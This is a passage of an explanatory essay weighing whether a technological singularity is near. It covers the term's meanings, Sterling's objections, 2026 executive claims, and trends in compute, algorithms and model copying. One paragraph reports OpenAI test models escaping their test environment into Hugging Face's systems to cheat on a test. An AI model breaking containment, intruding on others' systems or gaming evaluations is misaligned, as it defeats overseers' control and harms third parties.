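# Is a technological singularity approaching? The evidence from computing trends and commercial incentives

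## What it means to say that a singularity is near

A technological singularity is a supposed point after which technology changes too fast for people to predict what comes next from past experience. The term comes from mathematics and physics, where a singularity is a point at which some quantity grows without limit and the equations stop giving usable answers, as at the centre of a black hole. People who apply the term to history rarely mean that anything will literally become infinite.

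For decades, the idea of a technological singularity interested mainly a few mathematicians and a larger number of science-fiction writers. In 2013 one of those writers, Bruce Sterling, dismissed it as an ageing idea that nobody need fear. In 2026 the heads of several AI companies announced that the singularity was close or had already begun. These views differ partly because of thirteen years of new evidence and partly because the word "singularity" has at least five meanings, each with a different test.

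### Five meanings and their tests

The oldest use of the term is in an obituary of the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in 1957. In *John von Neumann*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. This is one sentence in a long memoir, and it leaves open which of the two men chose the word. *The Coming Technological Singularity*, by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), credits the word to von Neumann but adds that he seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, not the creation of a superhuman intellect. A singularity in this sense would be a break in the way people live, whatever the cause. It has no threshold that anyone could check, so someone in 1958 could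 have compared their own life with life in 1800 and argued that it had already happened.

The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism for a singularity. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966; dated 1965 by Vinge and others) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In the passage that Vinge quotes, Good defined this as a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Its successors could do the same, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. This process, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, is now called recursive self-improvement.

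Good's version has the clearest test of the five. The test is met when a machine designs a better successor without people doing the decisive part of the work, and the successor then does the same. It is doubtful whether this would lead to an "explosion". If the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than the machines' ability to find them, the process will start but peter out. Good's definition is also stricter than necessary, because a machine that beat every human engineer at designing machines would be enough to start the process, even if it were hopeless at everything else.

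Vinge shifted the emphasis to prediction. He called the singularity "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and he thought greater-than-human intelligence would cause it. He argued by analogy that the change would be fast. Animals adapt to problems about as fast as natural selection allows, whereas people can run through possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such simulations at far higher speeds would outpace people as people outpaced animals. He thought such intelligence could come from a computer or large network that "wakes up", links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman, or biological improvement of the brain.

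Arrival for Vinge therefore has two parts. A greater-than-human intelligence has to exist and drive progress, and forecasts that rest on human experience have to fail. The second part is awkward as a test, because forecasts fail all the time for dull reasons. Vinge did list signs to watch for along the way, such as automation taking over higher and higher levels of work and radical ideas becoming commonplace ever sooner. He also said, which is rarer, what people would see if he were wrong. Hardware improvement would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex design work, and the world would have very powerful computers of which none ever woke up. (He expected the event itself between 2005 and 2030.)

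Ray Kurzweil is the futurist whose 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* made the word popular. According to *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026), he agreed with Vinge that machines would pass human intelligence, and added that people would overcome the limits of their bodies and brains by merging with computers through nanotechnology and brain-computer interfaces. He put the merger around 2045. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) quotes him describing thinking machines as "a way of us expanding who we are". It also quotes the philosopher Susan Schneider, who objects that after enough changes the person who remains may not be the person who began. A singularity in Kurzweil's sense needs devices inside or closely coupled to a great many human brains, so better chatbots are only weak evidence for it.

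The last meaning is economic. The economist William Nordhaus uses "economic singularity" for a point after which advances in information technology make economic growth rise rapidly. National accounts would have to show a growth rate that keeps climbing, not just a single jump in output. An economic singularity does not require a machine that is conscious or that beats people at everything, so it could happen even if Vinge's singularity never does.

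### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity that grows exponentially grows by a constant percentage, so it always takes the same time to double and never reaches infinity. Exponential growth is therefore not in itself a sign that a singularity is coming, though people often treat it as one and call any fast growth "exponential". In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises with the quantity, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. In the invented numbers below, both kinds of growth start at 1 and take ten years to double for the first time.

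| Size reached | Exponential growth: year | Hyperbolic growth: year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 15 |
| 8 | 30 | 17.5 |
| 16 | 40 | 18.75 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 19.98 |

In the right-hand column the doublings take 10 years, then 5, then 2.5, and so on. The total never passes 20 years, however many of these intervals are added, so on paper the quantity becomes infinite in year 20. No real quantity can do that, because materials, energy or customers run out first. The curve therefore gives a date by which the rule behind it must have broken down.

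The columns also show why early data barely distinguish exponential from hyperbolic growth. After five years the exponential quantity stands at about 1.41 and the hyperbolic one at 1.33, a gap smaller than any realistic measurement error. A decade of rapid growth is compatible with either. Telling them apart requires several doublings, to see whether each takes less time than the last, and even then a temporary surge of spending can shorten a few of them. A singularity in Vinge's sense, however, does not require any quantity to become infinite. Steady exponential progress could carry machines past human ability, which would satisfy Vinge, who himself wrote loosely of an exponential runaway.

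### Compute, training and inference

Much of the evidence concerns computers and is stated in terms of compute and price-performance. Compute is the amount of calculation available or used. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each one an arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers that can have a fractional part. Price-performance is the calculation per second that a dollar of hardware buys.

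A modern AI system, usually called a model, is essentially a very large collection of numbers. During training, a computer runs the model on vast amounts of material, compares its output with a target or a score, and repeatedly makes small adjustments to the numbers. Training is expensive but happens once for each model. Each later use of the finished model, called inference, costs far less. Once a model is trained, its owner can run as many copies as the available computers will hold, whereas a human expert takes decades to produce and cannot be copied. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, opened the lecture printed in Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*, with this contrast, saying that there was one of him and that he had taken almost 40 years to make.

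An algorithm that gets the same result from half the operations in effect doubles researchers' compute. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by such algorithmic gains. So a claim about hardware alone, like Sterling's, covers only part of what determines how capable the machines become.

### Sterling's case against

The online magazine Edge (2013) published Sterling's essay twenty years after Vinge's. It is only a few paragraphs long. Sterling was attacking the singularity in Vinge's sense, a superhuman intelligence that abruptly ends the human era, and his occasion was the news that Kurzweil had taken an engineering job at Google. Google, he wrote, is a commercial enterprise and will not finance any such cataclysm. His reasons come down to five premises:

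1. Computer hardware is not running away beyond control.
2. Machines are no closer to self-awareness than they were in the 1960s.
3. The cloud (computing delivered over a network from distant data centres) and the wireless devices that use it are a different kind of thing from an artificial mind.
4. A singularity has no business model.
5. No major power group wants to provoke one.

Sterling wrote that "all the symptoms are absent" and concluded that the singularity was not happening. He expected a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbs, which is how Vinge himself described a future without superhuman intelligence. Sterling's phrases about runaways beyond hope of control and minds on nonbiological substrates also come almost word for word from Vinge. He was in effect judging Vinge's prediction by the list of symptoms Vinge had published, which is a fair way to argue against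 it.

But a missing symptom is evidence against an approaching singularity only if it should already have appeared, and Vinge had said that self-awareness might not appear that early. He expected self-aware machines to come after hardware substantially more powerful than the brain, and he thought the triggering event might surprise even the researchers responsible. His account roughly implied that there would be no self-aware machines in 2013, whether or not a singularity was due by 2030. The premise about self-awareness has a further problem, because self-awareness is not necessary for Nordhaus's economic singularity or for Good's loop, in which a machine with no inner life could still design a better one.

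Hardware is a better choice of symptom because Vinge relied on the hardware trend for his own forecast. But even for hardware, "not beyond control" is a weak finding, because smooth exponential growth looks orderly until it passes whatever level matters.

The premises about money and power are claims about motive, but Vinge had already argued that a singularity could happen without anyone wanting it. Every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage, so if one country or company abstains, another will get there first. If he is right, Sterling could be correct that no powerful group desires the end point and still be wrong about the outcome. Sterling would have to show that nobody wants the individual steps toward it. Vinge's argument, however, assumes that a series of individually profitable steps leads all the way to superhuman intelligence, and the steps could stop being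 profitable before then.

### The announcements of 2026

In May 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that humanity was standing "in the foothills of the singularity". Harsh Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, dates the remark to 20 May, after Google's annual developer conference, and reports that Hassabis described current AI agents as a dress rehearsal. Kahn places the phrase on a Stanford University podcast, so Hassabis may have used it more than once. In the quoted words, he claims only that the singularity is near, without saying what it would be.

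Elon Musk went further on 22 July, posting "We are in the Singularity", after saying much the same in January. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in July Musk was replying to a post about recent AI advances, including an incident at OpenAI. Models that the company was testing had broken out of their closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on the test. Musk did not define the term. The context suggests he meant either very fast progress, which is von Neumann's sense of the term, or machines slipping out of human control.

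Three days later Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) took him to mean that AI can now improve itself, which is Good's sense. Altman was more careful in a June 2025 essay where, as Shivam notes, he described a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguished it from a system that rewrites its own code with no human involved. Quiroz-Gutierrez contrasts Kurzweil's unmistakable break with Altman's gradual transformation, which starts while people are still in charge and daily life seems normal. Altman's claim is hard to refute because each new capability can count as evidence for it, while an uneventful week doesn't count against it.

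In an August letter, Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, told investors that the singularity had begun on 1 January. The Free Press Journal's *Stripe Tells Investors The Singularity Began On January 1* reports that they called the term vague and possibly overused, and pointed to a sharp rise in new firms. Stripe told Kahn that incorporations through its own service had more than doubled. Their use of the word is closest to the economic sense, but it rests on the number of new companies rather than on output, and a burst of one-person firms could leave the whole economy's growth rate about the same.

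Clark's statement is the most explicit. In his lecture to the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October, he said that the singularity "is here" and defined it as AI raising the pace of science and technology until people struggle to keep up. He cites Vinge, but his definition omits greater-than-human intellect, which Vinge considered essential. His evidence consists of AI contributions to long-standing mathematical problems, viruses that researchers designed with AI, and laboratory equipment that AI systems operate remotely. These striking examples show that the systems can do work at the frontier, but they do not measure the pace of science as a whole, which Clark expects to speed up "in the coming years". By his own definition, the singularity's arrival is still partly a forecast. The lecture's economic scenario also concerns the future. According to Asianet Newsable's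 *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026), Anthropic's economists modelled an extreme case in which American output rises from $30.77 trillion to about $44 trillion by 2030. That is growth of roughly 9 per cent a year, which would be an economic singularity only if growth kept accelerating afterwards.

All these speakers have a commercial interest in AI looking momentous, so their word alone is poor evidence that anything has arrived. Their statements are better evidence of what they want, as when Altman said he had been waiting for this his whole life.

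The replies mostly use stricter senses of the word than the speakers did. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in comments to Business Insider that Shivam relays, said that neither he nor, he thought, Altman believed the threshold had been met. He pointed out that Altman himself expected AI to do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. This is a strong objection if the word is used in Good's sense, because a company whose machines already ran the loop would not schedule a large part of it for later. Roman Yampolskiy, another computer scientist, said that "rapid progress is not itself the singularity". Clark's definition does count rapid enough progress in science as the singularity, so he and Yampolskiy could agree on every fact about that progress and still disagree about whether to call it one.

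Others argued over control. James Barrat, an author who has long warned about AI, sided with Altman and cited the Hugging Face break-in as proof that people had already lost control. Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that besides escaping a test environment, the AI would have to set its own goals and sustain itself. But these models were pursuing a task people had given them until OpenAI shut them down.

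In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that none of the executives had defined the term, so he tried several definitions. He argued that growth has not escaped control, since people can still switch the systems off, that people have not merged with machines, and that the future has not become impossible to foresee. To test for Good's ultraintelligent machine, he used a list of ten feats from a bet he had made about AI that matches or beats the best humans. By his count, current systems manage no more than two. This is a reasonable test of Good's definition but a weaker test of Good's loop, which needs superhuman ability only at building AI. Marcus doubts that any single moment will ever deserve the name and expects none this decade, though he allows that Hassabis's "foothills" is the safer claim.

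The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared the singularity to falling into a black hole, where a traveller passes the point of no return without noticing any change. If that is right, Altman cannot know that we have crossed that point, and Sterling could not have inferred from a lack of symptoms that the crossing was not under way. Bostrom sees "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement in current systems, but he says they lack continual learning, so working with one is like working with a brilliant recruit who is always on the first day of the job.

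## Computing power: what has grown, and how fast

In his essay for Edge, Sterling denied that computer hardware was "accelerating on any exponential runway beyond all hope of control". Several measures of hardware rose together for decades, then began to grow at different rates. Clock speed, the rate at which a processor steps through its work, has hardly moved in twenty years. The number of transistors on a given area of chip still grows, but more slowly than before. The amount of computation a dollar buys grows by about half each year, and the amount used to train a leading AI model has grown about fivefold a year.

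### Transistors and clock speed

A transistor is an electrical switch, and a modern processor contains billions of them. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised the doubling time to two years. The pattern has since been known as Moore's law, though it only describes how an industry has behaved.

Growth in transistor density has slowed. According to Nvidia, its 2016 P100 chip has 15.3 billion transistors on 610 square millimetres, and its 2022 H100 has 80 billion on 814. Density therefore rose from about 25 million to 98 million transistors per square millimetre, doubling about every three years. Two chips from one company are a rough gauge, but if this rate persists, density will grow about 10-fold in ten years, compared with 32-fold if it doubled every two years.

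Clock speed stalled more abruptly. Until the mid-2000s, smaller transistors also switched faster, and in 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM had worked out how to achieve this without overheating the chip. A switching transistor uses power in proportion to $C V^2 f$, where $C$ is its capacitance (how much charge it must move for a given voltage), $V$ the voltage and $f$ the switching frequency. If engineers shrink every dimension and lower the voltage by a factor of 1.4, capacitance falls by a factor of 1.4 and the square of the voltage by about 2, while the frequency can rise by a factor of 1.4. Each transistor then uses half the power and occupies half the area, so the heat from each square millimetre stays the same. Every generation of chips therefore had twice as many transistors, which ran 1.4 times as fast and no hotter.

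This pattern, Dennard scaling, ended because the voltage could not keep falling. Lowering the voltage at which a transistor turns on exponentially increases the current that leaks through it when it is off. If the voltage stays fixed, each generation still fits twice as many transistors into the same area, but each transistor uses as much power as before, so the heat doubles. The clock speed of Intel's processors had risen from 33 megahertz in 1990 to 1,000 in 2000, about 40 per cent a year. Intel reached 3,800 in 2004 and then cancelled its 4,000-megahertz model. Its fastest desktop processor of 2024 peaks at 6,200, an increase of about 2.5 per cent a year since 2004.

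Designers instead used the extra transistors to do more things at once. This did little for a lot of software, because each step has to wait for the one before, but it suited AI much better. Training a neural network is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers, and a chip can do thousands of those multiplications at the same time. The H100 runs at under 2,000 megahertz, a lower clock speed than an office computer had in 2004.

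### What a dollar buys

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated 5 November 2026) estimates that the price-performance of AI chips has grown 49 per cent a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, the research organisation divided the total peak performance of the AI chips sold by their total cost in constant dollars. It measured performance in bit-operations per second, which are operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so that a chip does not look faster merely because it uses less precise numbers. A dollar bought about 560 billion bit-operations per second at the start of 2023 and 1.4 trillion at the end of 2025.

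The 49 per cent average combines two very different periods. Price-performance grew by only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled annually as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over most of the spending. Twelve quarters with one big change of generation are not much data for fitting a trend, and the 90 per cent confidence interval runs from 36 to 66 per cent. But a longer comparison gives the same rate. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times the P100's launch price and has roughly 200 times the performance, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance. Over the nine years from 2016 to 2025, that is 49 per cent a year.

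Density and clock speed contributed only a modest part of that 200-fold gain. Most of the rest came from bigger packages of silicon and from circuits that do little except multiply tables of numbers. The measure should be treated with caution because it uses peak speeds from specification sheets, which real programs seldom reach, and prices that partly reflect bargaining power. Google's and Amazon's own chips look cheap in the data partly because those companies pay close to manufacturing cost, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's margin.

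### Compute per training run

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models, the most capable systems that work with text, has doubled every 5.2 months since 2020. This is roughly fivefold growth a year, with a 90 per cent interval of four to six times. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the same central estimate. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) finds slower growth of 3.5 times a year from 2012 to 2026, so the estimate depends on the start date and the models chosen. All these rates are far faster than any in the history of the transistor.

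The largest training run in Epoch's list, for xAI's Grok 4, took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. Developers rarely publish such numbers, so many of the recent figures are outsiders' estimates, and the true record may be higher.

Training compute grows fivefold a year, much faster than the chips themselves improve. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), breaks this growth into factors. Compute per dollar has grown about 1.5 times a year for six decades, and investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year over the past decade. Multiplied together, these give growth of about 3.75 times a year.

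Longer training runs may explain most of the remaining gap between 4 and 5. Epoch AI finds that the length of frontier training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 each year since 2020, and 3.75 times 1.4 is 5.25. Epoch also estimates that the cost of training grows 3.5 times a year, and multiplying that by the 1.49 from better chips gives 5.2. The two results agree more closely than the data justify, since the factors have wide margins of error and cover different years. But by either calculation, better chips account for only about a quarter of the growth in training compute, measured in doublings, and the rest comes from using more chips for longer.

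*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) reconstructs the total stock of computing power in the United States from official investment statistics and finds that falling prices drove almost all of its growth. Spending on computers in general rose only modestly, but the share that went to AI grew. As a rough proxy for that share, the paper compares Nvidia's revenue with all American investment in computer equipment. The revenue was equal to 1 per cent of that investment in 2001, 3 per cent in 2010 and 18 per cent in 2022.

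The factor of 2.5 for investment is also a long-run average. In Epoch's sales data, inflation-adjusted spending on AI chips roughly tripled from 2023 to 2024 and then grew by a factor of about 1.6 from 2024 to 2025.

### Algorithms and effective compute

To measure progress in algorithms, researchers usually fix a level of performance and estimate how quickly the compute needed to reach it falls. For ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects in photographs, one estimate from 2022 is that the compute needed halved every nine months, which is a fall by a factor of 2.5 a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes the estimate's 95 per cent interval as 4 to 25 months, equivalent to a factor of between 1.4 and 8 a year. For AI models generally, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of about 2 to 6 times a year.

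The method used by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, shows where the uncertainty comes from. They first put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability $C$ depends on its training compute $F$ like this:

$$C = k \log F + b$$

Here $k$ is how much capability rises with extra compute, and $b$ is the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of $k$ comes from three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Models in each family share a training recipe but differ in training compute, so the slope of capability against compute gives $k$, which averaged 0.168. Among frontier models, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year. On this estimate, a developer would have had to multiply compute by $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about 6, to match a year of better algorithms through compute alone.

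The value of $k$ varies considerably between the families. The LLaMA 2 models give 0.20 and an annual gain of about 4 times, whereas the LLaMA 3.1 models give 0.12 and about 20 times. When extra compute appears to add little capability, the calculation attributes more of the observed progress to algorithms. The full range is 1 to 50 times a year, where a factor of 1 means no algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues distrusted the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

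Genewein and colleagues use a factor of 3, near the low end of recent estimates for frontier models. Because factors multiply, it is easier to compare their contributions in doublings, which add up:

| Factor | Growth per year | Doublings per year |
|---|---|---|
| Compute per dollar | 1.5 times | 0.6 |
| Investment in hardware | 2.5 times | 1.3 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3 times | 1.6 |
| Effective compute | 11 times | 3.5 |

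They round total growth down to tenfold a year. Better hardware accounts for about a sixth of the doublings and better algorithms for nearly half. If algorithms improve only twofold a year, total growth falls to 7.5-fold, and if they improve sixfold, it rises to about 22-fold.

A deeper problem than the width of the range is that multiplying the factors assumes algorithmic progress would have happened however much compute people had. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) have evidence against this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. An earlier analysis had estimated the total algorithmic gain in language models from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000 times. They tried to account for this gain by removing the period's innovations from small modern models and measuring how much more compute the models then needed. The innovations they tested explained a factor of less than 10.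 On their reading of the literature, those they could not test added a further factor of less than 10, for a total of less than 100 at small scale.

The missing gain seems to appear only at large scale. Much of it comes from the transformer, the network design behind current language models, which replaced an older design, the LSTM, after 2017. In the experiments, the transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one, and the advantage kept growing with compute. Extrapolated to 2023 compute levels, the switch to the transformer and a better rule for balancing model size against data made up 88 per cent of the reconstructed gain, measured in logarithms. This is a long extrapolation, because the largest transformer tested had 29 million adjustable numbers, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model has. The improvements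 also overlapped. One set of changes would have reduced the compute needed by a factor of 21.7 if their separate gains had multiplied, but together they reduced it by a factor of 7.9.

If this is right, some of the growth listed under algorithms in the table is due to spending. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the consequence with a deliberately extreme model, in which capability rises in proportion to algorithmic quality only until quality catches up with the available compute, and then stops. In that model, if hardware stopped growing, capability would soon grow little too. So 10 times a year is a fair summary of a period in which budgets grew and algorithms improved together, but the algorithmic part might not continue without growth in budgets.

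### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, claimed that the growth rate itself is rising, which none of these rates implies, however high. He argued that growth stays exponential because each generation of technology provides the tools for making the next, and a new method takes over when an old one exhausts its potential. He added that success attracts resources, so the growth rate also grows exponentially, producing what he called "double" exponential growth. This outruns any ordinary exponential but, unlike hyperbolic growth, never reaches infinity in finite time, and Kurzweil accepted that growth rates would stay finite.

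Kurzweil's evidence was the calculating speed that $1,000 bought in 49 twentieth-century machines. By his reading, this doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. If the pattern had held, the doubling time would now be well under a year. Epoch estimates that it is 1.7 years, and the low end of its confidence interval is 1.4. Over 24 years, doubling every year multiplies price-performance by 17 million, while growth of 1.5 times a year, which is about Epoch's rate, multiplies it by 17,000. On the measure that Kurzweil thought most appropriate, the long-run growth rate looks roughly constant, as Genewein and colleagues also describe it, and slower than he believed in 2001.

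He also predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019 and, correctly, that price-performance would keep growing by other means. Growth in transistor density has slowed rather than stopped, but gains from specialised parallel chips have kept price-performance on its earlier trend, much as his account of one method taking over from another would suggest.

Training compute is Kurzweil's strongest evidence. Douglas and Verstyuk quote an earlier finding that the compute behind milestone AI models doubled every 18 months from 1952 to 2010 and every 6 months from 2010 to 2022. Growth accelerated in the way Kurzweil's theory describes, because people put more resources into a technology that had begun to produce results. But the growth rate rose only once, around 2010, and has been fairly steady since. Epoch's estimate of a 5.2-month doubling time after 2020 is only slightly shorter than 6 months,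 and it covers a narrower group of models. The rise around 2010 also came largely from AI taking a bigger share of the world's computing budget, a share that cannot exceed 100 per cent.

The most recent data show no new acceleration in physical computing capacity. Epoch AI calculates that the computing power of newly sold AI chips grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. Growth may have slowed further, but the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect buyers waiting for Nvidia's next generation of chips. The record size for a single AI data centre has grown faster, doubling every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Useful capacity is also growing faster than raw computing power. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, grew 4.6-fold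 in a year while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. One year of data is not enough to show whether that gap is widening.

AI research output has grown much more slowly than the computing power used to produce it. Douglas and Verstyuk found that AI papers and patents doubled every ten years while computing resources doubled every two. They explain the difference with a standard economic formula, $Y = A K^{\alpha} L^{1-\alpha}$, in which research output $Y$ depends on computing capital $K$, the number of researchers $L$ and a productivity term $A$. They set $\alpha$ at about 0.2, based on the share of income that research organisations pay to staff. Doubling $K$ alone then raises output by only 15 per cent, so it takes five doublings of computing to double research output. Their combined index of AI test scores has grown faster than papers and patents, doubling about every 2.5 to 3 years. A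 count of papers is a crude measure of progress, but on this model, exponential growth in computing does not accelerate research unless machines also take over the researchers' share of the work.

### Comparisons with the brain

Vinge and Kurzweil cared about hardware mainly because they wanted to know when it would match a human brain. Nobody can measure the brain in FLOP, so estimates of its computing power are indirect.

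In 1998, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer needed about a billion instructions per second to detect edges and motion as well as the retina does. Because the whole brain is about 100,000 times larger, he calculated that matching it would take $10^{14}$ instructions per second. In a 1999 book, Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per connection per second to get $2 \times 10^{16}$ calculations per second. The most thorough attempt is a report Joseph Carlsmith wrote for the foundation Open Philanthropy in 2020. He compared several methods, such as counting the signals between neurons and scaling up from artificial systems that imitate one part of the brain. Most of his estimates fell between $10^{13}$ and $10^{17}$ FLOP per second. He thought it more likely than not that $10^{15}$ would be enough to perform the brain's tasks,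 given the right software, and less than 10 per cent likely that more than $10^{21}$ would be necessary.

Epoch's price data imply that one H100 has a peak speed of about $1.6 \times 10^{16}$ bit-operations per second, or $10^{15}$ operations on 16-bit numbers. Newer chips such as the GB300 are a few times faster.

| Estimate | Operations per second | H100 chips needed at peak speed |
|---|---|---|
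| Moravec | $10^{14}$ | 0.1 |
| Carlsmith, central figure | $10^{15}$ | 1 |
| Kurzweil | $2 \times 10^{16}$ | 20 |
| Carlsmith, main range | $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ | 0.01 to 100 |

A single accelerator, which cost about $26,000 in 2025, has computing power comparable to a brain's by Carlsmith's central estimate. The largest known data centre has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, enough to match 15,000 brains even if each performs $10^{17}$ operations per second. Kurzweil's timetable was still too optimistic. He expected $4,000, in 1999 dollars, to buy one brain's worth of computing by 2019. At the average price-performance of late 2025, the same sum, adjusted for inflation, bought about a thirtieth of the computing he equated with a brain.

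Hardware in this range has existed since at least 2008, when Roadrunner, an American government supercomputer, passed $10^{15}$ operations per second. Another, Titan, came close to Kurzweil's figure in late 2012. Machines with the "computational power of a human brain" arguably already existed when Sterling mocked the idea a few months later, but none had become self-aware.

This counts strongly against the idea that a mind appears once a machine is fast enough. It is much weaker evidence on whether fast hardware is necessary. All these estimates are of the speed needed to match a brain's processing once somebody has the right program. Finding that program can take far more computation, at least with the methods that now work. At $10^{15}$ FLOP per second, a brain performs about $10^{24}$ FLOP in its first thirty years. Grok 4's training took about 500 times that. Roadrunner, the 2008 computer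 that may have been as fast as a brain, would have needed roughly 16,000 years at full speed to complete the same training.

The brain estimates may also be too low. If important computation happens inside individual neurons, one accelerator has far less computing power than a brain. Peak operation counts also exclude memory and the speed at which a chip can move data, and a shortage of either can leave most of the chip's circuits idle. The comparison can therefore support the claim that raw speed is no longer an obvious obstacle, but it can't support a predicted date for any development.

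### Where Sterling's premise holds

Sterling was right about chips, and his claim still holds. Density growth has slowed, clock speeds have barely moved since before he wrote, and price-performance has kept improving at roughly its old rate. But he was wrong to focus on chips. Milestone training runs had already begun to grow much faster around 2010, because developers were buying more hardware for each run. Better algorithms were also getting more out of each operation.

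Most of the increase in training compute since 2020 has come from companies deciding to spend more and train for longer, so the growth is not necessarily "beyond all hope of control". If companies stopped increasing spending and training time, growth would fall back towards the 1.5 times a year that better chips provide. Algorithms are harder to control, because nobody can withdraw a published method and it works on every suitable computer that already exists.

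## Cloud computing: from rented servers to many copies of one model

In his essay for Edge, Sterling called the cloud and its wireless devices "an entirely different cyber-paradigm" from the minds running on machines that people had imagined in the 1990s. That was a fair description of the cloud in 2013, but companies have since built data centres that can, by rough estimates, run millions of copies of a single AI model.

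### The cloud in 2013

Amazon began renting out servers by the hour in 2006. Software divided each physical server into several virtual machines, which behaved like separate computers, so unrelated businesses could share the same hardware. Sharing was cheap because the businesses were rarely busy at the same time. The servers mostly handled storage, websites, email and the parts of phone apps that ran remotely. When someone spoke to Siri, Apple's voice assistant, the phone sent the recording to a data centre, which returned an answer. Search engines divided their index of the web among thousands of machines, and each machine searched its own part.

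Cloud services didn't look much like a mind, but the same hardware could already run something closer to one. In 2012 Google researchers trained a neural network on images from YouTube for three days, using 1,000 ordinary servers, and one of its units came to respond to cats. So the two paradigms had begun to overlap before Sterling wrote.

Ordinary cloud services and AI now mostly run in different buildings. Neowin's *These are the biggest AI data centers owned by Big Tech* describes ordinary data centres, which still handle websites and email on standard processors, and AI sites, which have hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, much faster internal networks and liquid cooling.

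### Training clusters and inference fleets

A training cluster is a large number of chips working on one job. Engineers typically divide the chips into groups, each of which holds a full copy of the model and processes a different batch of training data. Each group calculates how to change the model's numbers so that it does better on that batch. The groups then average these changes over the network and apply the result, so they all start the next step with identical models. A training run repeats this many thousands of times. A slow connection or a broken chip can hold up every other chip, so developers keep training chips close together.

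An inference fleet needs much less coordination, because each small group of chips holds the finished model and answers requests without communicating with other groups. The fleet can therefore be spread across continents. The model writes one token (a short word or part of a longer one) at a time. Each group of chips works on many requests at once and keeps a separate record for each. Estimates of how many "copies" of a model can run usually count the requests being processed at the same time, although many of them share one set of chips.

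Epoch AI defines an AI data centre by its specialised hardware and notes that companies may use the same site to experiment on, train and deploy models.

### Why a model can be copied and a person cannot

A trained model is a file of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If it has 100 billion parameters and each takes up one byte, the file is 100 gigabytes, and a 100-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer it in eight seconds. The new copy then has everything the original learned in months of training. A person's knowledge depends on the connections between billions of neurons, and nobody can read those connections out of one brain and reproduce them in another.

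Genewein and colleagues add that an operator can copy a system's memory as well as its program. One agent could spend a day learning to use a company's software, and the operator could then start a thousand agents with the same memory. Identical models can also pool what they learn by averaging the changes to their weights, as computers in a training cluster do. But such fast communication could have a drawback. Genewein and colleagues cite the computer scientist Neil Lawrence, who argues that people form compact abstractions because they can communicate only slowly. Machines that exchange raw data might not need such abstractions and so might never form them. The paper suggests that training on human writing at least partly solves this problem.

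In ordinary use, copies of a model do not learn from one another. The model's parameters stay fixed, and whatever one copy produces remains in its own record unless somebody passes it on. Copies also share the original's weaknesses, so a thousand of them checking each other's work may all miss the same mistake.

### How many copies can run

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of $10^{15}$ FLOP per second, and keeps them at 20 per cent of that peak. Its model uses 100 billion parameters for each token and needs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The chips then produce

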